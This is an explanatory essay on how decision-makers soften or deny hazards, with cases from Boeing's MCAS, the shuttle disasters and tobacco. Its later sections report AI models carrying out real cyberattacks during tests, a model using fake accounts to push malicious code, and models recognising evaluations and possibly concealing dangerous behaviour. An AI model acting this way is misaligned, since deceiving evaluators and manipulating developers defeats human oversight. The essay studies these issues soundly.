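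Dickens's own paper applies the model to crime and predicts that harsher punishment can sometimes increase it. If the penalty is mild, law-abiding people need another reason for their honesty, so they persuade themselves that crime isn't worth much. A severe penalty is reason enough, so they don't form that belief and may give in when a good opportunity comes along. In his numerical example, raising the penalty from 1,043 to 1,500 units increases the crime rate from 4% to about a third. He cites experiments in which adults forbade children to play with an attractive toy. Weeks later, after the adults had withdrawn the threat, children who had been threatened with severe punishment were more likely to play with the toy than those threatened with mild punishment.

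### Do workers underestimate their own risks?

Workers as a group notice danger. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which those in industries with more injuries were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. In the safest industries, only 24% did. But a logger can know that his job is more dangerous than dressmaking and still underestimate the danger.

Some studies reviewed in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) find this kind of mistake, while others find fairly accurate perceptions. Construction workers tended to overestimate the risks of tasks they rarely performed and underestimate those of routine ones. The 915 workers surveyed on eight Norwegian oil platforms associated risk more with disasters and major accidents than with their everyday tasks.

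These results fit Akerlof and Dickens's theory, but they would also make sense if people simply stopped noticing familiar dangers. Yang (2025), in a newer theory of cognitive dissonance, uses the 1982 case as an example of people who gradually become desensitised to danger. Desensitisation takes repeated exposure, whereas a worker who wants to feel better about his choice could start believing, on the day he signs the contract, that the job is safe. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same workers before and after they accepted the job, rather than survey only people who already work there.

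Evidence on pay doesn't settle the matter either. Seabury and colleagues report that jobs with a higher risk of death generally pay more, while the evidence for non-fatal injuries is mixed. Extra pay suggests that people know about a danger when they take the job. Akerlof and Dickens already assume this, and their disputed claim is about what happens after people start work.

### Bénabou's model of groupthink

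Colleagues can correct a worker who fools himself, but in some groups they make his self-deception worse. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term *groupthink* in 1972 with a study of policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He listed eight symptoms, including an illusion of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters and self-censorship. Later researchers criticised his reading of the historical cases, but the idea is still used.

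The economist Roland Bénabou has tried to explain when denial spreads. An early version of his paper *Groupthink* (2008) opens with the physicist Richard Feynman's remarks on the space shuttle, whose managers and engineers gave very different estimates of the chance of failure. The 2013 version presents the finished model.

The players share a project, and all see the same news about whether it is worth pursuing. If the news is bad, each player can accept it or deny it, which here includes ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. Each then decides whether to carry on. Until the results come, the players feel hope or dread, depending on what they expect.

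Suppose five managers are each deciding whether to carry on with a project, which takes effort worth 1 unit. If the project is sound, each manager who carries on adds 2 units to what each of the five eventually receives. If it is unsound, each one who carries on subtracts 2 units instead. While they wait, they feel hope or dread equal to a quarter of the gain or loss they expect, so an expected gain of 10 brings 2.5 units of hope and an expected loss of 8 brings 2 units of dread. A manager who denies bad news is sure that the project is sound and that everyone will carry on.

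The news is bad. The table shows the total for one manager, who has to respond without knowing how the other four will react.

| This manager | The other four accept the news and stop | The other four deny it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the news and stops | 0 | −8 − 2 = −10 |
| Denies the news and carries on | −1 − 2 + 2.5 = −0.5 | −1 − 10 + 2.5 = −8.5 |

If the others stop, she does better to accept the news, because denial would leave her 0.5 worse off. If they carry on, denial leaves her 1.5 better off. Her own mistake loses her 3 in either case, 1 in effort and 2 in damage. But when the others are wrecking the project, accepting the news means living with a loss of 8 that she can't prevent. Denial then replaces 2 of dread with 2.5 of hope, a gain of 4.5 that outweighs the 3 she loses by her own mistake.

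Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Denial is contagious when other people's denial harms you, because it makes the truth more painful. When their denial helps you, it makes you less inclined to deny the truth yourself. Suppose the bad news were only that each manager's work would add 0.4 to everyone's result instead of 2. The others' misplaced enthusiasm would then help her, and her gain from denial would be 1.5 if they carried on, compared with 1.9 if they stopped. Denial may help teammates in this way when a sports team refuses to believe it is losing. In a company with a dangerous product, one person's denial is more likely to harm the others and so spread to them.

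The managers in the table are naive, since none of them suspects that she might have suppressed bad news. In Bénabou's main version, people are more self-aware. If they know that they always end up remembering good news, they can't treat the memory as evidence, so they rely on how likely good news was to begin with. With a starting probability of 80%, a manager in a group of deniers expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which brings only 1.5 in hope. Denial still beats acceptance, but only by 0.5.

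The same five people could therefore settle into realism or into denial. Let q be the starting probability of good news, G each person's gain if everyone carries on with a sound project, K each person's loss if everyone carries on with an unsound one, and a the share of the result that comes from a person's own work. Both outcomes can be stable, for some strength of hope and dread, if

(1 − q)(G + K) < (1 − a)K

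Here q is 0.8, G and K are both 10, and a is one fifth, so the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. Feelings must also have a moderate weight, between about 0.21 and 0.30 of the expected result in this example. If they mattered less, the managers would all face the facts, and if they mattered more, even a group of realists would stop facing them.

The right side grows when the project can do more damage and when members depend more on one another. Bénabou therefore expects collective denial in ventures that usually pay off but can occasionally end in disaster, especially if people can't easily leave. Denial should also spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs through a manager's mistake, while a manager loses little if a few workers are too optimistic, so workers have more reason to copy a manager's denial than a manager has to copy theirs.

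Bénabou's model leaves out two familiar explanations, fear of disagreeing and the assumption that a colleague knows something one doesn't, to show that denial could spread without them. Real committees have both at once. The model assumes that hopes and fears about the future affect people's welfare now, and that people have some control over what they notice or remember. Another version replaces both assumptions with a preference for learning the outcome later, so people avoid bad news instead of denying it. In that version, ignorance spreads if it leads people to take risks that fall on others.

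### How much of the model researchers have tested

The part of Bénabou's model about individuals has the best support. He cites experiments in which people received accurate information about how they ranked in intelligence or attractiveness. They adjusted their beliefs roughly as much as they should after good news and too little after bad news, but this bias disappeared when the ranks were random and so unrelated to their qualities. Another experiment assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and rewarded them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain, although their roles gave them no information about the price. But Hutmacher and colleagues note that critics argue some evidence of uneven responses to good and bad news is a statistical artefact of the studies' design.

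Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. Before the 2008 financial crisis, mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell when prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably did not secretly expect a crash. Their optimism may have been wishful thinking, or people who already expected house prices to rise may have been more likely to take such jobs.

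Even if all these managers were wishful thinkers, each might have become one independently. A direct test of contagion would give several groups the same bad news and vary only whether one member's persistence hurts or helps the rest. In 2013 Bénabou wrote that there was still no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, most of which began because something had gone wrong.

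## Softening: describing the danger as smaller than it is

*Softening* means admitting a danger but describing it as smaller, rarer or more ordinary than the evidence supports. People can do this through their choice of name, category or number. The managers in Bénabou's model could only accept bad news or deny it, but real decision-makers also have this easier option.

Suppose a relief valve at the chemical plant sometimes sticks, so pressure builds up in a tank. An engineer who wants approval could call the fault "delayed actuation". She could file it under maintenance, where nobody has to fix it before the plant opens. Or she could report that the valve sticks once in 10,000 uses when the records show once in 500. The name affects how seriously readers take the fault, the category affects who must deal with it and how soon, and the number directly affects p.

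A decision-maker who softens a danger still admits that it exists. If a critic objects that a valve sticks, she can agree and point to where she recorded it. The critic then has to argue about how serious the fault is, which takes more knowledge than showing that it exists.

Accurate technical language can sound just as mild. Chemical engineers say "loss of containment" when a substance escapes from the equipment meant to hold it. An outsider might find the phrase evasive, but engineers know that it covers everything from a dripping joint to a toxic cloud. "Delayed actuation" wouldn't mislead anyone either if every reader knew that the tank could burst. To distinguish technical language from softening, it helps to ask whether the decision-makers can tell from the description what might happen, and whether the writer uses the same term with colleagues who have no say in the approval.

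Perfectly neutral wording may not exist. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic prosody*, report that people are more likely to infer that "endocrination", an invented medical outcome, is bad if something "caused" it than if something "produced" it. The two verbs mean much the same, but "caused" usually appears with unpleasant words. A mild word is therefore weak evidence of a writer's motive, since every writer has to choose some word.

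### What a milder name does

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) asked 1,906 US residents to evaluate actions described with either a disagreeable term, such as "torture", or a related agreeable one, such as "enhanced interrogation". Another pair, according to the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*, was working at a "slaughterhouse" or at a "meat-processing plant". People judged the actions more favourably when they read the agreeable term.

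More detailed descriptions reduced the label's influence but did not remove it. A reader who knows exactly what the interrogators did has less need to guess from the label.

Walker and colleagues found that participants judged both the milder and the harsher descriptions to be largely truthful, and considered people who used them more trustworthy and moral than liars. This makes sense if people think of a lie as a false statement, because it is true that a slaughterhouse is a meat-processing plant. Walker says that avoiding false claims may give a speaker "plausible deniability of dishonesty". An official who describes a danger in milder terms may judge herself just as leniently.

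The participants were members of the public, and probably few of them knew much about the actions they were judging. A regulator with detailed information about a danger should be harder to sway. The researchers left the study of such terms outside the laboratory for future work, according to PsyPost's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*.

Milder language may also earn trust among people who already agree. Walker (2023) extended the research in a dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, with eight experiments and 4,828 participants. Political partisans thought speakers who used their own side's terms, such as "expand voting rights", were more trustworthy and open-minded than speakers who described the same policy neutrally. The experiments did not involve approving a hazard, but if project teams behave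 the same way, an engineer who insists on the plain word may seem less reliable to colleagues who want the project to go ahead.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

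For an investigation published in 2020, the US House Transportation Committee obtained the minutes of a Boeing meeting held in June 2013. Staff at the meeting worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an existing system, and to use the name MCAS only internally. A Boeing employee whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan.

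Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX.

The milder name had some technical basis, because speed trim also moves the stabiliser automatically. But few people would expect an addition to a familiar system to overpower a crew. Boeing had reason to know that MCAS might, because in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds.

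Walker's participants were less influenced by a name when they had more detail, but Boeing used the milder name as part of an effort to limit how much regulators and pilots would examine. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time from 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5. That year Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the increase.

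The House committee blamed the crashes on many failings, including production pressure, bad assumptions about pilots and weak oversight, so a blunter name might not have prevented them. It's unclear how much of this was rationalisation, since rationalisers believe their own descriptions. Using one name with colleagues and another with regulators suggests that some people didn't believe the description they gave regulators. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but in 2022 a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors had charged.

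### Columbia's foam as a maintenance matter

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. When Columbia returned 16 days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's original specifications did not allow any debris from the tank to hit the shuttle. But foam came off on most flights and chipped the heat-resistant tiles, which technicians repaired after landing. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA staff and contractors had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance or "turnaround" issue. They treated the damage as something to repair before the shuttle's next flight, and no longer as a threat to the flight in progress.

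This mattered because each category came with different duties. NASA had classed earlier large losses of foam as in-flight anomalies, which staff had to resolve or formally explain before the next launch. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. This time managers only assigned an "action" to study the cause, and they let the deadline slip until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

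While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing and failed each time. Managers who already thought of foam as a maintenance matter saw little reason to look, and without photographs nobody could show them that this strike was different.

Engineers had estimated the damage to Columbia using a computer model based on tests with pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit the shuttle was about 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. Managers did receive a warning about this difference, but it was in the last line of a slide, under a heading about how cautious the test data were.

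Most foam strikes were a maintenance matter, and NASA couldn't have grounded the fleet for every chipped tile. Its mistake was to put a much larger strike in the same category. Organisations often have good reasons to move a fault into a less urgent category, such as tests showing that it can't spread. NASA downgraded Atlantis's foam strike without any such finding, and managers no longer had to resolve the problem before they launched again.

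### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman investigated an earlier shuttle accident, the loss of Challenger in 1986 after the seals in one of its boosters failed. In an appendix to the presidential commission's report, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones.

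To make such small fractions easier to picture, Feynman imagined launching a shuttle every day. NASA would expect to lose only one in nearly 300 years by the managers' figure, but three or four a year by the engineers' figure.

The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights, with two shuttles lost. The table compares both estimates with a programme of that length.

| Chance of loss per flight | Average time between losses at one launch a day | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
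|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 days | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 274 years | 0.00135 | About 1 in 1.1 million |

By the end of the programme, NASA had lost a shuttle about once every 68 flights. Two accidents are too few to establish the true risk, which could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, and NASA changed the shuttle after each one. Even so, the record fits the engineers' estimate well and is almost impossible to reconcile with the managers'.

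Feynman described one such disagreement. A range safety officer had studied earlier rockets and found that about 1 in 25 failed. He thought special care might bring this down to about 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be, in which case they had reported a requirement as though it were a measurement.

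Some very low risk estimates are well founded. Airlines have flown enough to know that fatal accidents are rare, but NASA had no comparable record. It had flown the shuttle 24 times before the Challenger disaster, and would have needed about 300,000 flights without an accident to be 95% confident, from flights alone, that the chance of losing a shuttle was below 1 in 100,000 per flight.

An error of this size in the chemical process example would understate p by a factor of 1,000 and cut the calculated expected loss to $20,000, so almost any benefit would appear to justify approval.

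### Anthropic's "low" and METR's review

NASA's managers at least gave a figure that later flights could contradict, whereas AI developers often summarise a risk in a word. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' *misalignment* as low. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model computes its answers or actions in a way that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find clearly objectionable. A misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research.

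That one word summarises a series of judgements. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic divides misalignment into types and defines the risk of each as the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Anthropic rates these factors in words too. It rates the chance of some known types of misalignment as high, because it has seen examples, but expects little catastrophic harm from them. Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If they were good at it, a lack of evidence of plotting would be much weaker evidence that they weren't plotting.

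Anthropic called the risk "low" when it could have defended a milder term. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's explanation that its claims implied a "very low" risk, but that it raised the rating because of uncertainty. It had used "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to incidents in which Anthropic's models had carried out real cyberattacks during tests.

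Anthropic has been less consistent about how to categorise those incidents. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the attacks were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. Both descriptions are partly true, but an engineer can correct a network setting in an afternoon, while misaligned behaviour casts doubt on how the company trains its models.

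In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

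The reason a risk is low matters because it affects how much the risk would grow with a more capable model. To take invented figures, suppose a model capable of catastrophe could do 1,000 units of damage, has a 1% chance of being misaligned, and has safeguards that would miss 10% of the harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. Suppose a second model could do only 4 units of damage, but has a 50% chance of being misaligned and safeguards that would miss half the harm. The expected loss is again 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1. A company could call both risks low. If its next model could do 1,000 units of damage and nothing else changed, the expected loss would stay at 1 in the first case but rise to 250 in the second.

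Anthropic's position is somewhere between these two, since its case relies partly on what its models can't do. It also has some evidence that it would notice serious trouble. After missing one incident in its first search, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But thezvi points out that Anthropic didn't notice the internet connection until it went back through old tests.

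Legislators and board members can understand a one-word rating and see when it changes. It also commits the company to a verdict that outsiders can dispute. A percentage might only look more scientific, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. Anthropic published 186 pages of reasoning with its rating, so it was hardly using one word to avoid explaining its judgment.

But "low" has no agreed size, and someone could apply it to either of the shuttle estimates. Adding more words doesn't always make the size clearer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes an earlier rating of "very low but not negligible", which Anthropic explained by saying its models posed no "significant" risk of contributing "significantly" to later catastrophe.

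Calling a risk "low" also doesn't show how close a model is to a more dangerous level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a separate danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

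METR's agreement on misalignment makes it hard to accuse Anthropic of softening the rating itself. However, the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report for the October review and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They object mainly to the confidence a reader might take from the word "low". If Anthropic had written "low, mainly because these models can't yet do enough damage", readers would have known that the rating might not apply to the next model.

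## Denial: refusing the danger, its meaning or its consequences

*Denial* goes further than softening. It is the refusal to accept that a danger exists, that it means what it appears to mean, or that it calls for action. The sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished these three refusals in *States of Denial* (2001), while studying how people respond to news of atrocities, but people deny hazards in much the same way.

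### Cohen's three forms

*Literal denial* is the claim that something did not happen or is not true. If the chemical plant's records show that a relief valve sticks, a manager might say that it has never stuck.

In *interpretive denial*, a person accepts the facts but gives them a different meaning. The manager might agree that the valve opened late but say that this isn't a fault, because new valves always do it while they settle in.

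In *implicatory denial*, a person accepts the facts and their usual meaning but not what follows from them. The manager might agree that the valve is faulty and that the tank could burst, then open the plant on Monday because repairs are another department's job.

Only literal denial sets p directly to zero. Interpretive denial removes the valve's late opening from the list of possible causes of an accident. In implicatory denial, the manager accepts the engineers' values for p and L but ignores the result. Another test might change the mind of someone who thought the valve never stuck, but it would not help against implicatory denial, because the manager already believes the tests.

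Interpretive denial is close to softening, and some of Cohen's examples, such as "moderate physical pressure" for torture, could be either. A speaker who softens still admits some danger, as when a manager calls the late opening a minor fault. Saying it is no fault at all would be denial.

People can also move from one form to another. In 1990 Cohen began researching the torture of Palestinian detainees for B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation. He recalls people responding that it didn't happen, that something happened but wasn't torture, and that it was morally justified anyway. If one person gives all three answers, moving to the next as each one fails, that suggests a yes to Test A, because the person keeps the conclusion after losing every argument for it. But if the answers come from different people, each may have held one position all along.

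Cohen points out that a denial may be true, a deliberate lie, or something in between, when people half know a fact and avoid looking at it. He adds that, strictly speaking, people can deny only what they know at some level. An inspector who never received a valve's records isn't in denial when she says she knows of no fault.

### Excuses about the harm and excuses about the doer

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, the criminologists Sykes and Matza (1957) described five excuses that young offenders use. They argued that most delinquents share the ordinary view that crime is wrong, and that these excuses let them make an exception for themselves before they offend. The table adds the example of an invented plant manager.

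| Technique | A young offender | A plant manager | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of injury | I only borrowed the car | The leak did nobody any harm | The harm |
| Denial of the victim | He deserved it | The neighbours knew about the plant when they moved in | The harm |
| Denial of responsibility | My friends led me into it | Head office set the opening date | The doer |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The police are crooks | The inspectors have never run a plant | The doer, by way of the critics |
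| Appeal to higher loyalties | I couldn't let my friends down | My workers need these jobs | The doer |

In denial of the victim, the speaker may agree that somebody got hurt but doesn't count it as a wrong.

Denial of injury is the only one of the five that includes a claim about the danger that a regulator can check. The manager's statements about head office and the inspectors may both be true, but they don't affect how often the valve sticks. The jobs are a real benefit and belong in B, but they don't make the tank stronger.

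Adults use these techniques too. According to *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, researchers have also used them to explain fraud and embezzlement, and they partly overlap with Albert Bandura's later theory of *moral disengagement*, which describes how people stop censuring themselves while taking part in harm.

### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

Cigarettes were widely sold long before scientists showed how dangerous they were, so tobacco companies only had to keep the permission they already had. By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer and promising to pay for research. The body they created to fund it, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, offered well-paid work to scientists willing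 to cast doubt on the evidence, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Five years later, someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson proposed adding text to cigarette advertisements to counter the industry's critics. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, calling it the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a means of "establishing a controversy" (SourceWatch, *Smoking and Health Proposal*).

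The tobacco companies only needed people to think that experts disagreed about whether cigarettes were safe. That belief gave smokers a reason to put off quitting and legislators a reason to wait for the next study.

Doubt that smoking caused cancer was sometimes honest. In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He was a consultant to the tobacco industry, but other scientists could test his hypothesis, and the results counted against it. Smokers who quit lowered their risk, for example, which is hard to explain if their genes were to blame. An honest doubter has to become less doubtful after results like this, whereas Brown & Williamson planned to keep the controversy going.

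The industry later changed its argument. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes companies telling courts that "everyone knew but no one had proof". By this argument, people who started smoking in 1962 and later got lung cancer had only themselves to blame, which is Sykes and Matza's denial of the victim. People can suspect a danger without proof, but a suspicion strong enough to oblige smokers to stop should also have obliged manufacturers to warn them.

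### What insiders may have believed

The 1969 proposal is good evidence of a plan to influence the public but much weaker evidence of what its author thought about cigarettes. The author wrote in the same passage that a controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". The author may have believed that the public had been misled, or may have written this as any advertiser would.

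Other documents come closer to showing what people in the industry thought. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer, at least as one link in a chain of events. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive.

In 1994 the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies swore before Congress that they believed cigarettes were not addictive and that the evidence on disease was inconclusive. Prosecutors investigated but never charged them with perjury. To convict them, prosecutors would have had to prove what each man believed, and a company's files can't prove that its chief executive had read a memo written 31 years earlier.

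In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades. Some of the people involved must have been lying, while others may have been rationalising.

Scientists who took the tobacco industry's money could also be sincere. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal documents to examine industry lawyers' role in choosing which projects to fund. A lawyer can defend a client without corrupting researchers, by paying for honest studies that are unlikely to find harm.

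### What a clean test is worth

"There is no evidence of harm" can mean that nobody has looked, that a poor test found nothing, or that a good test found nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how different these are.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI model has a certain dangerous capability. A test for it never gives a false alarm, but it doesn't catch every dangerous case. Let d be the chance of danger before the test and s the test's *power*, the share of dangerous cases that it catches. After a clean result, the chance that the capability is dangerous is

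d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)]

For example, if 200 of 1,000 such capabilities are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones misses 20. All 800 harmless ones pass, so 20 of the 820 that pass, or about 2.4%, are dangerous. If the test catches only 30%, it misses 140, and about 15% of the 940 that pass are dangerous.

| Share of dangerous cases caught | Dangerous cases that pass | All cases that pass | Chance of danger after a clean result | Break-even loss, as a multiple of the benefit |
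|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 5 |
| 30% | 140 | 940 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% | 9 |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 99% | 2 | 802 | 0.25% | 401 |

A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the test can detect danger. A clean result from the weaker test lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 15%, so someone who was worried beforehand should still be worried. A test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous cases for a clean result to lower that chance below 1%.

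The last column gives the limit from the expected-loss comparison. After a clean result, going ahead makes sense if the possible loss is less than 41 times the benefit for the 90% test, or less than 6.7 times for the 30% test.

Several weak tests can together make a strong one if they are independent. If ten such tests each catch 30% of dangerous cases and all ten are clean, the chance of danger falls to about 0.7%. But if the dangerous cases that escape one test would escape all of them, ten clean results provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 15%.

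Selective publication does even more damage. Suppose a company pays for ten such studies of a dangerous product. On average, three will find the harm. If the company publishes only the other seven, a reader who thinks those are the only studies will put the chance of danger at about 2%. Since the test never gives false alarms, anyone who saw even one of the three unpublished studies would know that the product was dangerous.

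### Models that suspect a test

The usefulness of a safety test for an AI model depends partly on whether the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception and *evaluation awareness* (recognising that it is being tested) could appear harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test for misalignment).

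This figure doesn't show how much a clean result should lower the estimated danger, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Suppose a test would catch a dangerous model in 90% of runs if the model suspected nothing, but the model suspects a test in 96% of runs. The initial chance of danger is again 20%. If suspicion changes nothing, one clean run reduces this to 2.4%. If suspicion makes a dangerous model hide its behaviour half the time, the test catches 47% of dangerous cases and the chance is about 12% after a clean run. If suspicion always makes it hide, the test catches less than 4% and the chance is still about 19%.

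Repeating the test might help. In the worst of these cases, the model would suspect nothing in about four of 100 runs, and the chance of catching it at least once would be about 97%. But this works only if suspicion varies at random, and the few runs that don't arouse suspicion may be the ones that offer no opportunity to misbehave.

Developers know less about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, which is the important question. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts of its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was,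 or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

The same uncertainty affects apparent progress. During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could explain the better results, but improved training would mean fewer dangerous models, whereas greater awareness could mean that the test now misses more of them.

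Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their results seem to have depended partly on what they thought was being tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only roughly.

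This kind of mistake produces false alarms, which the earlier calculation assumed would not happen. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails half of the safe ones, a model that passes has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, instead of 2.4%. The larger problem is that half the safe models fail.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models scoring better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help to compare models. But a test can rank models correctly without showing how much danger remains in the best one. Experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence at all.

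A developer would be denying the danger if it knew that a test was unlikely to detect it and still cited a clean result as proof that the danger didn't exist. Publishing the clean result along with signs of the model's test awareness isn't denial, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that such awareness makes their results harder to interpret.

### When each side should have to prove its case

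A regulator who literally required every developer to prove that a product is harmless would refuse everything, because no test with a power below 100% can bring the chance of danger to zero. With the 90% test, refusing all 820 capabilities that pass would block 20 dangerous ones and 800 harmless ones. By the expected-loss comparison, that is worth doing only if the loss from a dangerous capability is more than 41 times the benefit of approving a capability.

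False alarms can threaten useful products too. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Americans had no other approved low-calorie sweetener at the time, so a ban would have been hard on people with diabetes. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't apply to humans, and the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

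Putting the burden of proof on the proposer is reasonable when there are specific grounds for suspicion and the loss could be very large or irreversible. The case is stronger if the proposer also controls the information that outsiders would need. New medicines meet most of these conditions, and American drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A highly capable AI model can meet all of them, especially if the developer plans to publish its weights.

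The burden should fall on objectors when the suspicion is faint and people could easily undo the harm, as with most new chair designs. If there is only a 1% chance that a product is dangerous, even a clean result from the 30% test reduces it to 0.7%, and a possible loss of 100 times the benefit would not justify refusal.

When the proposer has the burden of proof, the standard has to be one that a safe product could meet. For instance, a regulator could ask for a test that catches at least 96% of dangerous cases instead of proof that there is no danger.

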